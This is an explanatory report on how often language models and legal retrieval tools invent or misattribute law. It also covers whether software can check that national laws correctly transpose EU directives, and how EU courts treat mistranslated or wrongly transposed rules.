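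## Do language models invent law, and does access to the real texts stop them?

Language models invent law, and giving them the real texts reduces this but does not stop it. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that answer from a legal database and found unsupported claims in 8% to 48% of answers, depending on the system and the law. The risk is probably highest for the national laws of small countries, because training data contains much less text about them than about EU law.

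### What the early tests counted

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, ran more than 800,000 queries about US federal court cases on four models, without giving them any documents. When a database held the answer, such as which court had decided a case, they counted any answer that didn't match it as a hallucination, but did not count refusals to answer. For harder questions, such as the main legal point of a judgment, they asked twice and counted a hallucination if the two answers contradicted each other. This method misses any mistake that a model makes both times. On direct questions, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

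These rates are too high to apply to legislation today because the models are old, the random sample of judgments included many obscure ones, and models seem to cite statutes more reliably than judgments. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents that models such as o3 and GPT-4o cited in exam answers, and found that 66.9% of the precedents were false or misquoted, compared with 14.8% of the laws.

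Legal publishers presented retrieval as the solution to hallucination, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put just over 200 questions to three commercial tools in spring 2024 and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it, even if the source was real and the link worked.

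Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's research tool on one in three. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). A low hallucination rate can also mean that a tool gives fewer complete answers. Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete 62% of the time, partly because it searched only Thomson Reuters's own articles about legal practice.

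### Have the rates fallen since?

ChatGPT's default models invented far fewer case citations in mid-2024 than in 2023, but a version from late 2025 invented more again. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive versions and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. The GPT-3.5 versions invented about 25% of their citations, the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from November 2025, invented 6.57%. The researchers counted only cases that did not exist or whose name and reference did not match, so the full error rate must be higher.

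Even the lowest of these rates would matter in a table of concordance, because the tables are long. If a model fills in 100 rows and each reference independently has a 1.23% chance of being invented, the chance that the table contains at least one invented reference is 1 − 0.9877¹⁰⁰, or about 71%. At a rate of 6.57%, the table would contain six or seven invented references on average.

People make mistakes too. LLRX describes an October 2025 test by the evaluation company Vals AI in which specialised legal tools answered 78% to 81% of research questions correctly, ChatGPT with web search 80%, and lawyers 69%. In a separate trial with 127 law students, those who used a retrieval tool introduced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI, while those who used a reasoning model without retrieval introduced more.

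Newer models reason better about law, but reasoning scores do not measure how often models invent it. Claude Fable 5 had the top score on Vals AI's *LegalBench* on 13 October 2026, at 88.56%. Most of the benchmark's tasks supply the text to be analysed, so a model has little opportunity to make up an article of law. There is no known published figure for how often the newest models invent statute references.

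*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026), the test most relevant to candidate states, asked three freely available models which article governed a given matter, first in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and then in Saudi Arabia's much less documented equivalent. The models had no documents to consult, and the prompt allowed them to answer that no such article existed.

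In Alrajeh's test, 94% to 100% of answers about the GDPR were right, while 60% to 77% of answers about Saudi law cited the wrong article. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference. Accuracy depended on which law the question was about, presumably because far more has been written about the GDPR. Because of usage limits, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers, but the gap between the two laws is too wide for chance to explain. Stronger models might do better.

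A candidate state's competition act or waste act is closer to the Saudi law than to the GDPR. A model that fills in a table of concordance from memory may therefore get the EU column right and the national column wrong, and the correct EU column would make the national one look trustworthy. The Saudi errors were also hard to spot. Where a right answer existed, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of it, so a reviewer who looked one up would usually find a real article nearby in the same law. The models gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 91% of their invented citations, so asking a model how sure it is would not help much.

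### Why the real texts are not enough

Das and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, retrieval, on the GDPR in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French. They paired four models with two search methods, one that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and another that compares meanings. The table gives the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

| Model | GDPR, word search | GDPR, meaning search | Civil code, word search | Civil code, meaning search |
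|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (open model) | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small open model) | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

The search method mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 did better with keyword search and GPT-4 with search by meaning, so a ministry cannot judge a system by its model alone. The small open model, which a ministry could most easily run on its own computers, was usually the worst. Most faulty answers contained a single unsupported claim, which is easier to miss than a wholly invented answer.

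A stricter measure counts only claims that the evidence contradicts, so its rate should never be higher than the main measure's. But for GPT-5 with word search on the civil code, the stricter rate is 16.6% and the main rate is 8.3%. The two measures probably compare the answers with different texts. If so, a claim that accurately repeats an irrelevant passage could pass the main measure and fail the stricter one, and the rates in the table would be too low.

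Fetching the wrong passage is a particular danger in law because, as Magesh and colleagues explain, relevance depends on more than similar wording. If a drafter asks how long the police may keep a suspect's data, a search could easily return the GDPR, which has many rules on storing data but does not cover police investigations. The EU has a separate directive for those. Even if the search finds that directive, the model may follow the GDPR because its training data contained far more text about that law.

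A search can also return law that has changed. Lexis+ AI described a test for abortion restrictions that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, citing a judgment that was still valid but discussed the old test. EU law has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the EU publishes corrections to its acts separately and leaves the original text online.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for 2,082 corrected passages in a public collection of EU law used to train models and found 95.5% of them still uncorrected. For example, the French version of the directive on working time in road transport required employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two. Gracia then showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages side by side and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time,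 little better than chance. When each passage was dated and the correction was labelled, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time.

Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools, and an AI model did nearly all the reading and judging, so the exact figures need confirmation. It is still plausible that a database holding several versions of an act should attach the date and legal status to every passage it sends to the model.

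Updating the database matters as much as labelling. In July 2026 an amending law changed some deadlines in the EU's AI Act and added prohibitions. Albania's government is using an AI module to adapt the act. If the module's database dates from before the amendment, the draft could contain the old deadlines even though every citation in it would lead to a genuine text.

A model can also attach a real citation to a claim that the source does not support. Asked about camping on state land, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri statute as in force and cited the state supreme court judgment that had struck it down. Westlaw's tool quoted a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) also describes cases where Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled judgment without citing the judgment. The researchers suspect that the software hides citations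 to judgments marked as bad law, which leaves a lawyer with no citation to check.

Questions with a mistaken assumption cause further errors, though the evidence on how many is mixed. Magesh and colleagues found that the commercial tools did best on such questions, but some of their questions were absurd, such as whether a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. Das and colleagues used more plausible ones, such as how companies must submit their assessments to a public registry under the GDPR, which has no such requirement. In a set of questions written by a legal expert, GPT-5 with word search made unsupported claims in 31% of its answers to GDPR questions with a mistaken assumption, compared with 23% for all GDPR questions. There was no such difference for questions on the civil code.

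Officials will unintentionally ask for articles that don't exist. An official who asks "Which article of our law implements Article 13 of the directive?" is assuming that one does, and the answer matters most when none does. In Alrajeh's test, the models invented an answer to 48% of the Saudi questions that had no correct article, although the prompt allowed them to say there was none. A safer prompt would ask whether any article implements the rule and, if so, require the model to quote it.

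Specialist products are not necessarily safer than general ones. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 questions about the AI Act to five purpose-built assistants and three general systems with web search or simple retrieval. Only two of the purpose-built assistants consistently did better than the general systems. The organisers had invited about 50 companies, universities and individuals, so the five that accepted may have been more confident in their products than most.

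### What invented law looks like in a draft

A model can invent law in different ways in legislation than in a court filing. The examples below are hypothetical, and the last column gives the result of looking up each reference.

| Invention | Example | What a reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Amending a provision that does not exist | A bill replaces paragraph 4 of an article that has three paragraphs | A real article, and the error only on counting its paragraphs |
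| Citing a repealed act | A bylaw gives inspectors powers under a waste act that parliament replaced five years ago | A real act, possibly with no sign that it is out of force |
| Filling a gap in the directive | The directive leaves time limits to each state, but the draft says it requires a decision within 60 days | A real directive with no such limit |
| Inventing a match in a table of concordance | The table pairs a duty to publish decisions with an article on the authority's budget | A real article on another subject |
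| Citing the wrong level of law | The draft cites a law for a deadline that only a bylaw sets | A real law without the deadline |

The crudest inventions are the easiest to catch. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of errors by legal AI systems, gives the example of a citation to Article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles. Software can reject that citation without interpreting the law. The classification has separate categories for citing a real article that does not say what the model claims, and for citing the right article but the wrong paragraph.

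Confusing levels of law may be a special risk in accession work, because candidate states often put a principle in a law and the details in bylaws. In Alrajeh's test, models cited an invented article in six of nine answers about deadlines that appeared only in the Saudi implementing rules. Nine answers are too few for a reliable rate, but the mistake is easy to make when the deadline itself is correct.

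A model's most damaging invention is probably a requirement that fills a gap in the law, because it can look like a policy decision. If a ministry believes that the EU requires a decision within 60 days, nobody will ask whether the authority has enough staff to meet the deadline. If a model invents a match in a table of EU and national provisions, the ministry believes it already has a rule, so nobody writes one.

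### Invented references in official documents

Governments have already received and published documents with invented references. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to Australia's employment department, the Associated Press reported. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model. The same year, the American news outlet NOTUS found that a White House report on children's health cited several studies that did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and did not confirm that anyone had used AI.

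Neither document was a law, and it is unclear whether any enacted law contains a reference that a language model invented. Court experience suggests that professional responsibility alone will not keep such references out. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, some written by lawyers and others by people without a lawyer, and the number kept growing even as judges imposed penalties.

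Invented citations are also more likely to be discovered in court filings, because the other side has a reason to look up every case. Few people have such a reason to check the cross-references in a bill, especially if the government and the opposition agree on it. A wrong reference in a statute would not prove that a model had written it, since EU legislation cited the wrong regulation number long before ministries had language models.

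The European Ombudsman's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025) allows staff who handle complaints against EU institutions to use the Commission's in-house tool to look up basic information, such as applicable national laws and case law. It warns that this use "may be limited" because of language models' well-known inaccuracies. Staff may not use the tool to decide whether a complaint is admissible or what its outcome should be.

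The notice covers only the Ombudsman's own office and a pilot that ran on GPT-4o, so it does not bind the Commission. But enlargement officials reportedly use GPT@EC to judge how far candidates' laws match the acquis, which is harder than finding which law applies. If the Ombudsman's caution is justified for the simpler task, a candidate state can reasonably ask which model the Commission uses, which versions of its laws it receives, and who checks the articles the model cites.

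## Can language models tell whether a national law matches a directive, or draft one that does?

Software can often find the national provision that corresponds to an article of a directive, as long as someone has already picked out the right national law. It is harder to judge whether that provision does everything the article requires, and no known test measures how often language models judge this correctly. There is also no known test in which lawyers scored a whole law that a model drafted to transpose a directive.

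### Why similar wording proves little

To check conformity, a reviewer lists the directive's duties, finds the national provisions that deal with each one, and decides, with reasons, whether they cover it fully, partly or not at all. How closely the provisions follow the directive's wording is a poor guide to whether they cover its duties.

The EU's directive on recreational craft, for example, requires states to ensure that nobody supplies a boat or puts it into service unless it meets certain requirements. Nanda, Siragusa and colleagues compare two national versions in *Unsupervised and Supervised Text Similarity Systems for Automated Identification*. Luxembourg copied the directive's sentence and inserted the name of its market surveillance department. Ireland made it an offence to supply a product that does not meet the requirements.

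The Luxembourg text is much closer to the directive, but a reader still has to look elsewhere for the department's powers. The Irish text creates a penalty but does not mention putting a boat into service, so it might not cover someone who imports an unsafe boat for personal use. Whether that is a gap depends on the rest of Irish law.

Many systems that match directives to national law nevertheless compare wording. The simplest treats each provision as a list of words, ignores their order, and gives more weight to rare ones. A word's weight is the number of times it appears in the provision multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of provisions in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. The similarity of a directive article A and a national provision P is then:

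similarity(A, P) = A·P / (|A| × |P|)

A score of 1 means the two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means they have no words in common.

Like the overlap scores for translations, this measure can score a wrong text above a correct one. Suppose the rule on competition fines reads "The maximum fine is not less than 10% of worldwide turnover". One national draft leaves out "not". Another reads "The authority may impose a penalty of up to 12% of global sales". Nanda and colleagues' system deletes very common words before comparing texts, including "not" in English. The first draft, which reverses the rule, would score a perfect 1. The second draft complies but would score 0 because it shares none of the remaining words.

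### What similarity systems can find

These systems find matching provisions fairly well, but were not designed to judge those provisions. *A Text Similarity Approach for Automated Transposition Detection of European Union Directives* (Nanda, Di Caro and Boella, 2016) presented an early system that covered only five directives, which Ireland or the United Kingdom had transposed. The researchers scored it against the states' own tables of concordance. Adding synonyms from the EU's official thesaurus did not improve the results.

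The later study covered 43 directives in three countries. Two legal researchers matched the provisions by hand, and the table shows how well the best similarity method reproduced their matches. The F-score combines the share of the system's matches that are correct with the share of all correct matches that it finds. Kappa measures how much the two researchers agreed beyond chance. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

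| National law | F-score of the software | Kappa of the two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg (French) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Italy (Italian) | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Ireland (English) | 0.70 | 0.48 |

The software did best on Luxembourg's law, which stays close to the directives' wording, and worst on Irish law, where the two researchers also agreed least. Some of its apparent errors may therefore be debatable cases. Experts would probably disagree more often about conformity, because they would have to judge what each provision achieves as well as which provisions belong together.

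These F-scores also overstate how well the system would work in practice. For each directive, the researchers used the similarity cut-off that gave the best result, which a ministry could not identify without already knowing the answers. They left out directives with many national measures, and the system searched only the national acts that implement each directive.

A system can also correctly match a national provision to a directive when the provision leaves part of the directive out. One EU directive requires shipowners to have insurance when their ships enter a member state's port, and lets states require it in their territorial waters too, if international law allows. The matching Irish provision covers only ports. Two of the systems got credit for finding this match, although Nanda and colleagues describe the provision as only a partial implementation. The omitted part is optional,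 so a lawyer might well find nothing wrong, but the system's score doesn't measure whether the implementation is partial or adequate.

Finding the right national law is much harder. *Pairing EU directives and their national implementing measures* (Ferrod, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2023) collected 906 directives and about 939,000 articles of national law from Italy, France, Spain, Ireland and Austria, and used articles of the directives as search queries. With a standard word-matching method, the first result came from a law implementing the directive only 23% of the time, and on average about 1.2 of the first ten results did. A method that compared meanings got the first result right only 11% of the time. Neither method was trained for the task, so a modern system should do better.

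Two details of that study matter for candidate states. The researchers could not use about a fifth of the 11,726 national measures they had listed, because of broken links, missing references and badly formatted texts. They also filtered out provisions that recur in many laws, including those on fines, because they are little help in identifying a law's subject. That is sensible for a search engine, but it could remove a provision that the directive on competition fines requires.

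*Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring the Application of EU Law* (Sartor and Dal Pont, 2025) describes a later, experimental system that scores how closely national provisions align with EU ones. The system comes from FACILEX, an EU-funded project on judicial cooperation, and Audrito and colleagues presented it in 2024. It converts the provisions into graphs and numerical representations of their meaning, then compares them. The score may help an official decide which law to read first, but it cannot replace the reading, because a law that copies 39 of a directive's 40 duties and omits the last will usually score higher than one that meets all 40 in its own words.

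### Asking a language model directly

Unlike the similarity systems, a language model can explain in words why two provisions match. Audrito, Spada and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Towards semi-automating European legislative harmonisation analysis*, using the EU's rules for the European arrest warrant, under which one state arrests a suspect and surrenders them to another. A legal expert drew up a glossary of 198 concepts from the EU text. The model then looked for each concept in the laws of France, Germany, Italy, Portugal and Spain. For each concept, it had to quote the national passage, label the match as exact or partial, and add a note.

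The researchers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet over three other models because it was more accurate and tended to leave out an answer rather than invent one. The expert checked the model's answers and also whether the concepts it had left out were missing from the national law. Reviewing only the completed rows would have missed any concepts the model had wrongly left out. The researchers report very good results.

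The conditions were favourable, though. Legal experts had already placed the relevant national passages beside each EU article, so the model did not have to find them. All the texts were in English. The one expert who judged the answers had also written the glossary, and might have overlooked the same things in both tasks.

The model also matched concepts rather than duties, so it could miss a change from "shall" to "may" in a national law that mentions every concept in the EU text. In one French result, the model found no direct counterpart for the EU text's reference to a detention order of at least 12 months, though according to its output, other French rules on custodial sentences might imply it. A lawyer would have to read those rules to find out whether this is a real gap or a harmless difference in drafting.

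Another approach is to compare the decisions that the two laws lead to. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, turn EU provisions into formal rules that a computer can apply, and compared the rules by the decisions they produce. A ministry could do the same with a directive and a national draft. In the 48-hour week example, comparing decisions for the farm and the factory exposed two errors that were hidden because both texts said "48 hours a week".

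A computer can instantly run every case for a rule with ten yes-or-no conditions, because there are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. Writing the formal rule is the difficult part. Sartor and Dal Pont point out that anyone who translates a legal text into logic has to choose one interpretation among several. If a model chooses the same wrong interpretation for both the directive and the draft, the two will give the same result in every case, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

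All these methods also depend on a complete list of duties, and counting the word "shall" will not produce one. One passage in *EURO-5K* (2026), a benchmark for finding reporting duties in EU law, requires member states to report on their energy and climate policies. The next sentence says that the Commission "shall" treat certain reports as meeting another requirement, which does not bind the states. Because the EU published about 180,000 legal acts between 1952 and 2023, Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues (2025) developed two automatic ways of finding such rules in *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation*, one that analyses grammar and one that uses a trained model. If software misses a duty, the table of concordance has no row for it, and even a perfect comparison of the other rows will not reveal the gap.

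Recent benchmarks on regulatory compliance test a related but different task. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well models assess compliance with AI regulation, and *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines tools for the same purpose. In the challenge that Virgolin and colleagues ran, the general systems had to answer in a few sentences and cite articles of the AI Act. A compliance checker applies one law to a set of facts, such as a company's product, but a transposition checker has to compare two laws across all the facts that might arise. A good score on compliance is therefore weak evidence that a model can check transposition.

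Companies already sell this comparison as a service. Deloitte's *Using Legal Rover to reduce EU directive impact analysis time* describes a tool that uses language models to link the articles of EU directives to Dutch law and analyse the choices Dutch lawmakers made. Deloitte is describing its own product, so this is evidence that clients want such tools, not that the tools are accurate.

### What the study for the European Parliament found

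Sartor and Dal Pont reviewed the field in October 2025 for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. They found a few experimental projects that offer limited help in particular areas of law and have not yet been tested under real working conditions. They still see great opportunities because language models have improved so much since most of these projects began.

They expect models to translate national laws for comparison, search for implementing provisions by meaning, summarise long texts and produce tables of concordance. They also suggest comparing a directive with all its national transpositions at once. This may be their most valuable idea, since a ministry rarely has the staff to read 27 national laws in more than 20 languages. If 24 states have given inspectors a power that the candidate's draft lacks, the drafters should find out why. The directive may leave the matter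 open, or several states may have copied the same mistake.

The study names the main obstacles as hallucination, unexpected mistakes and opacity, meaning that nobody can trace how a model reached its conclusion. It suggests asking the model for an explanation, having expert lawyers check the results, and requiring systems to cite the specific articles and evidence behind a conclusion. The model's explanation is useful because a lawyer can look up the articles it cites, but the explanation is also generated text, so it may not give the real reason for the grade.

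Existing EU software does much less than Sartor and Dal Pont hope for. LEOS, the Commission's open-source editor for legislation, is meant to detect obligations, rights and penalties in a draft, but as far as they know, it does so only to a limited extent. They propose adding automated comparison to THEMIS, the platform for notifying the Commission of national measures. Commission officials reportedly already use GPT@EC to assess candidate countries' laws, ahead of the experiments that Sartor and Dal Pont recommend.

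### Can a model draft the law?

The Commission's study of AI drafting covers what officials wanted rather than how well models draft. For *AI-based solutions for legislative drafting in the EU*, Fitsilis and Mikros (2024) interviewed 11 experts from Commission departments in mid-2023 and expanded a list of possible software functions from 34 to 61. Each expert then chose the five they wanted first. Six picked a function that links an act's recitals to its articles. At least four experts chose each of 11 functions, which included text generation by a language model, detecting differences between language versions, and detecting obligations and penalties.

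The interviewees believed that AI could improve the quality and efficiency of drafting, but insisted on human oversight. The study concludes that most of the functions don't need a language model. This helps ministries with small budgets, because simpler software can, for example, check a draft for undefined abbreviations, and it will give the same answer every time.

Two competent drafters will write different laws from the same directive, so a test would have to score each draft on whether it implements every duty in the directive, adds none by accident and fits the rest of national law. Similarity to the law parliament passed would be a bad measure for the same reason as similarity to the directive.

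Tests of legal reasoning in several languages offer only indirect evidence on this question. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models from Meta's Llama family and two of Google's faster Gemini models on seven sets of tasks, five of them legal. Accuracy was often below 50% on a benchmark built from 340 law exams, compared with over 70% on a general test of whether one sentence follows from another. The Gemini models scored about 24 percentage points higher than the Llama models on the same task.

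Results tended to be better in languages whose grammar is closer to that of English. The models' answers were most stable in English, but not always most accurate. They were also vulnerable in every language when the researchers altered letters and words in the input. A ministry could therefore get different grades for two versions of a bill that differ only in a typing error.

The exam scores are out of date, because the researchers chose cheap models to fit their budget and today's best models are far stronger. But the finding on languages may still be relevant. Of the 15 languages in the study, only Turkish is the official language of a candidate state. The tasks built on EU law could not have covered Turkish, because the EU does not publish its law in that language.

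### Gaps in the text and knowledge outside it

Supporters of automated comparison can point out that the alternative is often no comparison at all. Ministries are short of staff, half of the Commission's checks run late, and the two legal researchers who matched Irish provisions agreed with each other only moderately. A model can compare every duty with every provision in a statute book, and fatigue doesn't affect its work. When it flags a duty as missing, a lawyer can check this fairly quickly.

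Suppose a candidate state has to check 1,000 provisions, of which 50 have gaps. A tool that finds 80% of the gaps and wrongly flags 10% of the sound provisions will produce 135 warnings, 40 of them real. Lawyers can check those 135 provisions instead of all 1,000. The other 865 will still contain 10 gaps, which lawyers are less likely to find because the tool did not flag them.

The opposing argument is that whether a national law conforms to a directive depends on facts that neither text contains. National courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as possible, so their judgments may have supplied what a statute seems to lack. Courts may also have read a correctly worded provision so narrowly that it no longer meets the directive. Audrito and colleagues deliberately left judicial decisions out of their data. An official who works with the Luxembourg department, or its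 counterpart in Tirana, will also know whether it can stop the sale of an unsafe boat.

Giving a model the relevant judgments and procedural codes would answer part of this objection, but it would not supply knowledge that nobody has written down, and candidate states have little case law on provisions they adopted only recently. Models are more suitable for finding gaps in a draft than for certifying that there are none, because the objection is much weaker against the first kind of answer. If a model reports that a draft contains no rule on appeals, a lawyer can usually check this from the text, but to check a report that the draft complies, the lawyer has to know how the courts and the authority will apply the rule.

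Nobody knows whether real tools come close to the 80% and 10% in the example. To find out, researchers would have to compare a model's judgments with expert findings, provision by provision. The expert reports on 65 directives that Zhelyazkova and colleagues analysed could supply such findings for member states. But such material is generally hard to obtain, because states send their tables of concordance to the Commission in confidence and in no standard format.

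There is no known test of this kind for Albanian, Macedonian, Montenegrin, Serbian, Ukrainian or Georgian. A test on English translations, like the one on the arrest warrant, would not fill the gap, because translation errors would distort the results. The candidate governments are best placed to run such a test, since they hold their own tables, the Commission's comments on those tables and the laws in the original language.

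## What happens in law when a mistranslated or wrongly transposed rule takes effect?

A mistranslated rule is still law, and so is a statute that transposes a directive wrongly. Courts can often work out what the EU meant, but this may take years, and the mistake can harm someone who followed the text as printed. People in member states have several ways to challenge such mistakes, while those in candidate states have few until their country joins.

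### Twenty-four versions and no original

All 24 official language versions of an EU act have the same legal force, a principle called equal authenticity. The EU institutions draft mostly in English, but the English text has no higher rank in court. A mistranslated version therefore also counts as law, and a court has to find a single meaning for all 24.

The Court of Justice held in *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita*, a 1982 judgment on when a country's highest courts must refer a question to it, that interpreting EU law involves comparing the language versions. If they diverge, judges look to the purpose of the rule and the general scheme of the legislation around it. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), the Court added that a highest court need not examine every version but must bear in mind the divergences it knows about, particularly those the parties have pointed out.

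Van der Jeught's *The Duty to Compare Language Versions of EU Law* (2026) shows that this method can be hard on people who read only their own language. The Dutch company Heuschen & Schrouff made an error in its customs declaration for Vietnamese rice paper because the Dutch version of the rules differed from the others. The Dutch authorities had long applied the faulty version themselves, but three years later they made the company pay, and the Court found that an experienced importer should have made enquiries. Dirk Endendijk, the farmer who tethered calves with rope when the Dutch text mentioned only chains, was treated more leniently. A Dutch court found him guilty but imposed no penalty, partly because his case had helped to clarify the law.

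In October 2025 the Court treated readers of a faulty text more leniently. EU rules bar certain state aid to firms in difficulty, with an exception for small firms less than three years old. The Romanian version mistakenly applied the exception to small firms "at least" three years old. Two Romanian companies, 13 and 18 years old, each received a pandemic grant of about €1,945. In 2021 the Commission corrected the Romanian text, which had been in force for more than six years, and the authorities then demanded the money back.

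The Court held in *On Air Media* that the correction applied from the beginning, since otherwise two incompatible versions would have been in force at the same time. But the companies could keep the grants because they had relied on a clear text, on the authorities' decisions and on the Commission's approval of the scheme, and could not be blamed for not checking the other language versions.

Van der Jeught finds this hard to reconcile with the Dutch cases, in which the text also seemed clear, and would let national judges protect people who acted in good faith. Mańko (2016) goes further in *Multilingualism, Divergent Authentic Versions of a Legal Rule and Legitimate Expectations*, proposing that people be able to plead in their defence that they followed an authentic version, above all in tax, customs and criminal cases. The Court has not adopted such a general defence, so a company that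 follows a mistranslation cannot be sure whether it will have to pay.

### Is a wrong translation worse than none?

The Court is much stricter with the authorities when a language version does not exist. Skoma-Lux, a Czech wine importer, faced a fine for customs infringements between March and May 2004, around the time the Czech Republic joined the EU. The rules had not yet appeared in Czech in the Official Journal. The customs authorities argued that the finance ministry had put a Czech version online and that an experienced trader knew the rules anyway.

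In *Skoma-Lux sro v Celní ředitelství Olomouc* (2007) the Court rejected both arguments. If the EU has not published an act in a new member state's language, the state cannot enforce the act's obligations against individuals, even if they could have learned of them in another way. Before the ruling, Polish judges had refused to enforce such acts, while Estonia's Supreme Court had held that professionals should know EU law. Bobek (2007) describes very similar disputes over sanctions that customs authorities imposed on importers immediately after accession.

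The Czech special edition was still incomplete 18 months after the Czech Republic joined the EU. After a query in November 2005, the head of the EU's publications office told the president of the Czech Supreme Administrative Court that 171 of the 219 volumes had appeared.

Under *Skoma-Lux*, the Czech Republic could not enforce the customs rules against its own importers, but it was still obliged to the EU to comply with them from the day it joined. The Court did not require states to reopen final decisions, so a company that had paid its fine without appealing generally did not get it back.

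A state that joins the EU with part of the acquis untranslated would be in the same position. A machine translation on a ministry's website would not fill the gap, because only publication in the Official Journal counts. Montenegro would therefore need a formal exception to use Croatian texts.

Publishing a hurried translation lets a state enforce the rule, but it can create a problem for citizens. A company that could have ignored the unpublished rule is now bound by the meaning that the 24 language versions share, which may differ from the text it reads. Language models make hurried publication tempting, because a ministry can quickly fill every gap with text that looks finished. Delay also causes harm. Until a food safety regulation appears in the national language, the authorities cannot enforce its duties against a producer, and the producer's customers go without the protection.

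### Corrections after publication

The EU can correct a published act with a corrigendum or by adopting a new legal act, called a correcting act. The Commission normally uses correcting acts for errors of substance, while the Parliament and the Council mostly use corrigenda (Baryń and Kowalski, 2024, *Correction of Errors in Legal Acts of the European Union*).

Some corrections come very late. The Commission did not correct the Romanian version of a 2003 directive on energy taxes, which had left out certain products, until 2022. A 2017 regulation on feed additives repealed the wrong acts in every language and disturbed the market before the Commission corrected it the following year. Correction can be quick once somebody spots an obvious error. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2024) gave member states eight days to comment on a correction to the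 Czech version of the European Media Freedom Act.

Bobek (2009), in *Corrigenda in the Official Journal of the European Union*, objected to how the EU used corrigenda. He distinguished corrections of typing and layout mistakes from corrections that change a rule's meaning, for example by making a positive sentence negative. He argued that the second kind are really amendments and should apply only to the future. In *On Air Media*, which concerned a correcting act rather than a corrigendum, the Court chose retroactive effect. It addressed the unfairness that worried Bobek by protecting the companies' legitimate expectations.

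Prieto Ramos (2020), in *Facing Translation Errors at International Organizations*, counted 42 corrigenda in 2005 that fixed translation errors in French or Spanish versions of EU texts, and 150 in 2015. The share of corrected errors that were mistakes of content, such as omissions and wrong meanings, rose from about half to almost 80%. The Spanish version of one directive described for-profit organisations as having no profit motive.

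Biel and Pytel calculated correction rates for Polish versions by dividing the number of corrigenda published in a year by the number of acts adopted in that year and the previous two years. Their figures include corrections of errors already in the English text.

| Polish versions | 2006 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigenda to all EU legal acts | 73 | 189 | 169 | 131 |
| Correction rate, regulations of the Parliament and the Council | 3.8% | 11.8% | 20.9% | 13.0% |
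| Correction rate, directives of the Parliament and the Council | 7.0% | 29.3% | 17.7% | 15.2% |

The Commission aims to keep the correction rate for translations of its own acts below 0.5%, but this is not the same as the error rate. Of the 189 corrigenda in 2015, 61 fixed acts from before 2013, and the calculation leaves those acts out of the denominator. An act can also need several corrigenda, and errors that nobody reports are not counted.

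The number of corrigenda can be a misleading measure of translation quality. EU institutions issued only ten corrigenda to the Polish versions of Parliament and Council regulations in 2004–2006, soon after Poland had sent in thousands of pages of corrections to its accession translations. They issued 82 in 2015–2017, when the translations were much better. Biel and Pytel suggest that the early count was low because the institutions had fixed many errors before publication and national authorities did not yet know the corrigendum procedure well. A new member state may therefore have few corrigenda because its translations are good or because nobody is looking for mistakes.

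Szabados points out that discrepancies between the language versions of EU legislation affect the national laws that implement it. If a drafter copies a mistranslated phrase from a directive into a statute, a later corrigendum corrects the directive, but the mistake stays in the statute until parliament amends it.

### When national law falls short of a directive

In the constructed example of the 48-hour week, the national law left out the words "including overtime", so a factory could have its staff work 56 hours every week. If this happened in a member state, a worker at the factory could try three arguments in court to have the directive's limit applied.

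The first is that the judge should read national law in line with the directive. This duty comes from *Marleasing* (1990), in which a Spanish company asked a court to annul another company on a ground found in the Spanish civil code. Spain had not transposed an EU directive that listed the only permitted grounds, and this ground was not among them. The Court of Justice held that the Spanish judge had to interpret national law, as far as possible, in the light of the directive's wording and purpose. The duty applies even between two private parties, but it does not allow a judge to contradict the clear words of a statute, or to create or increase criminal liability.

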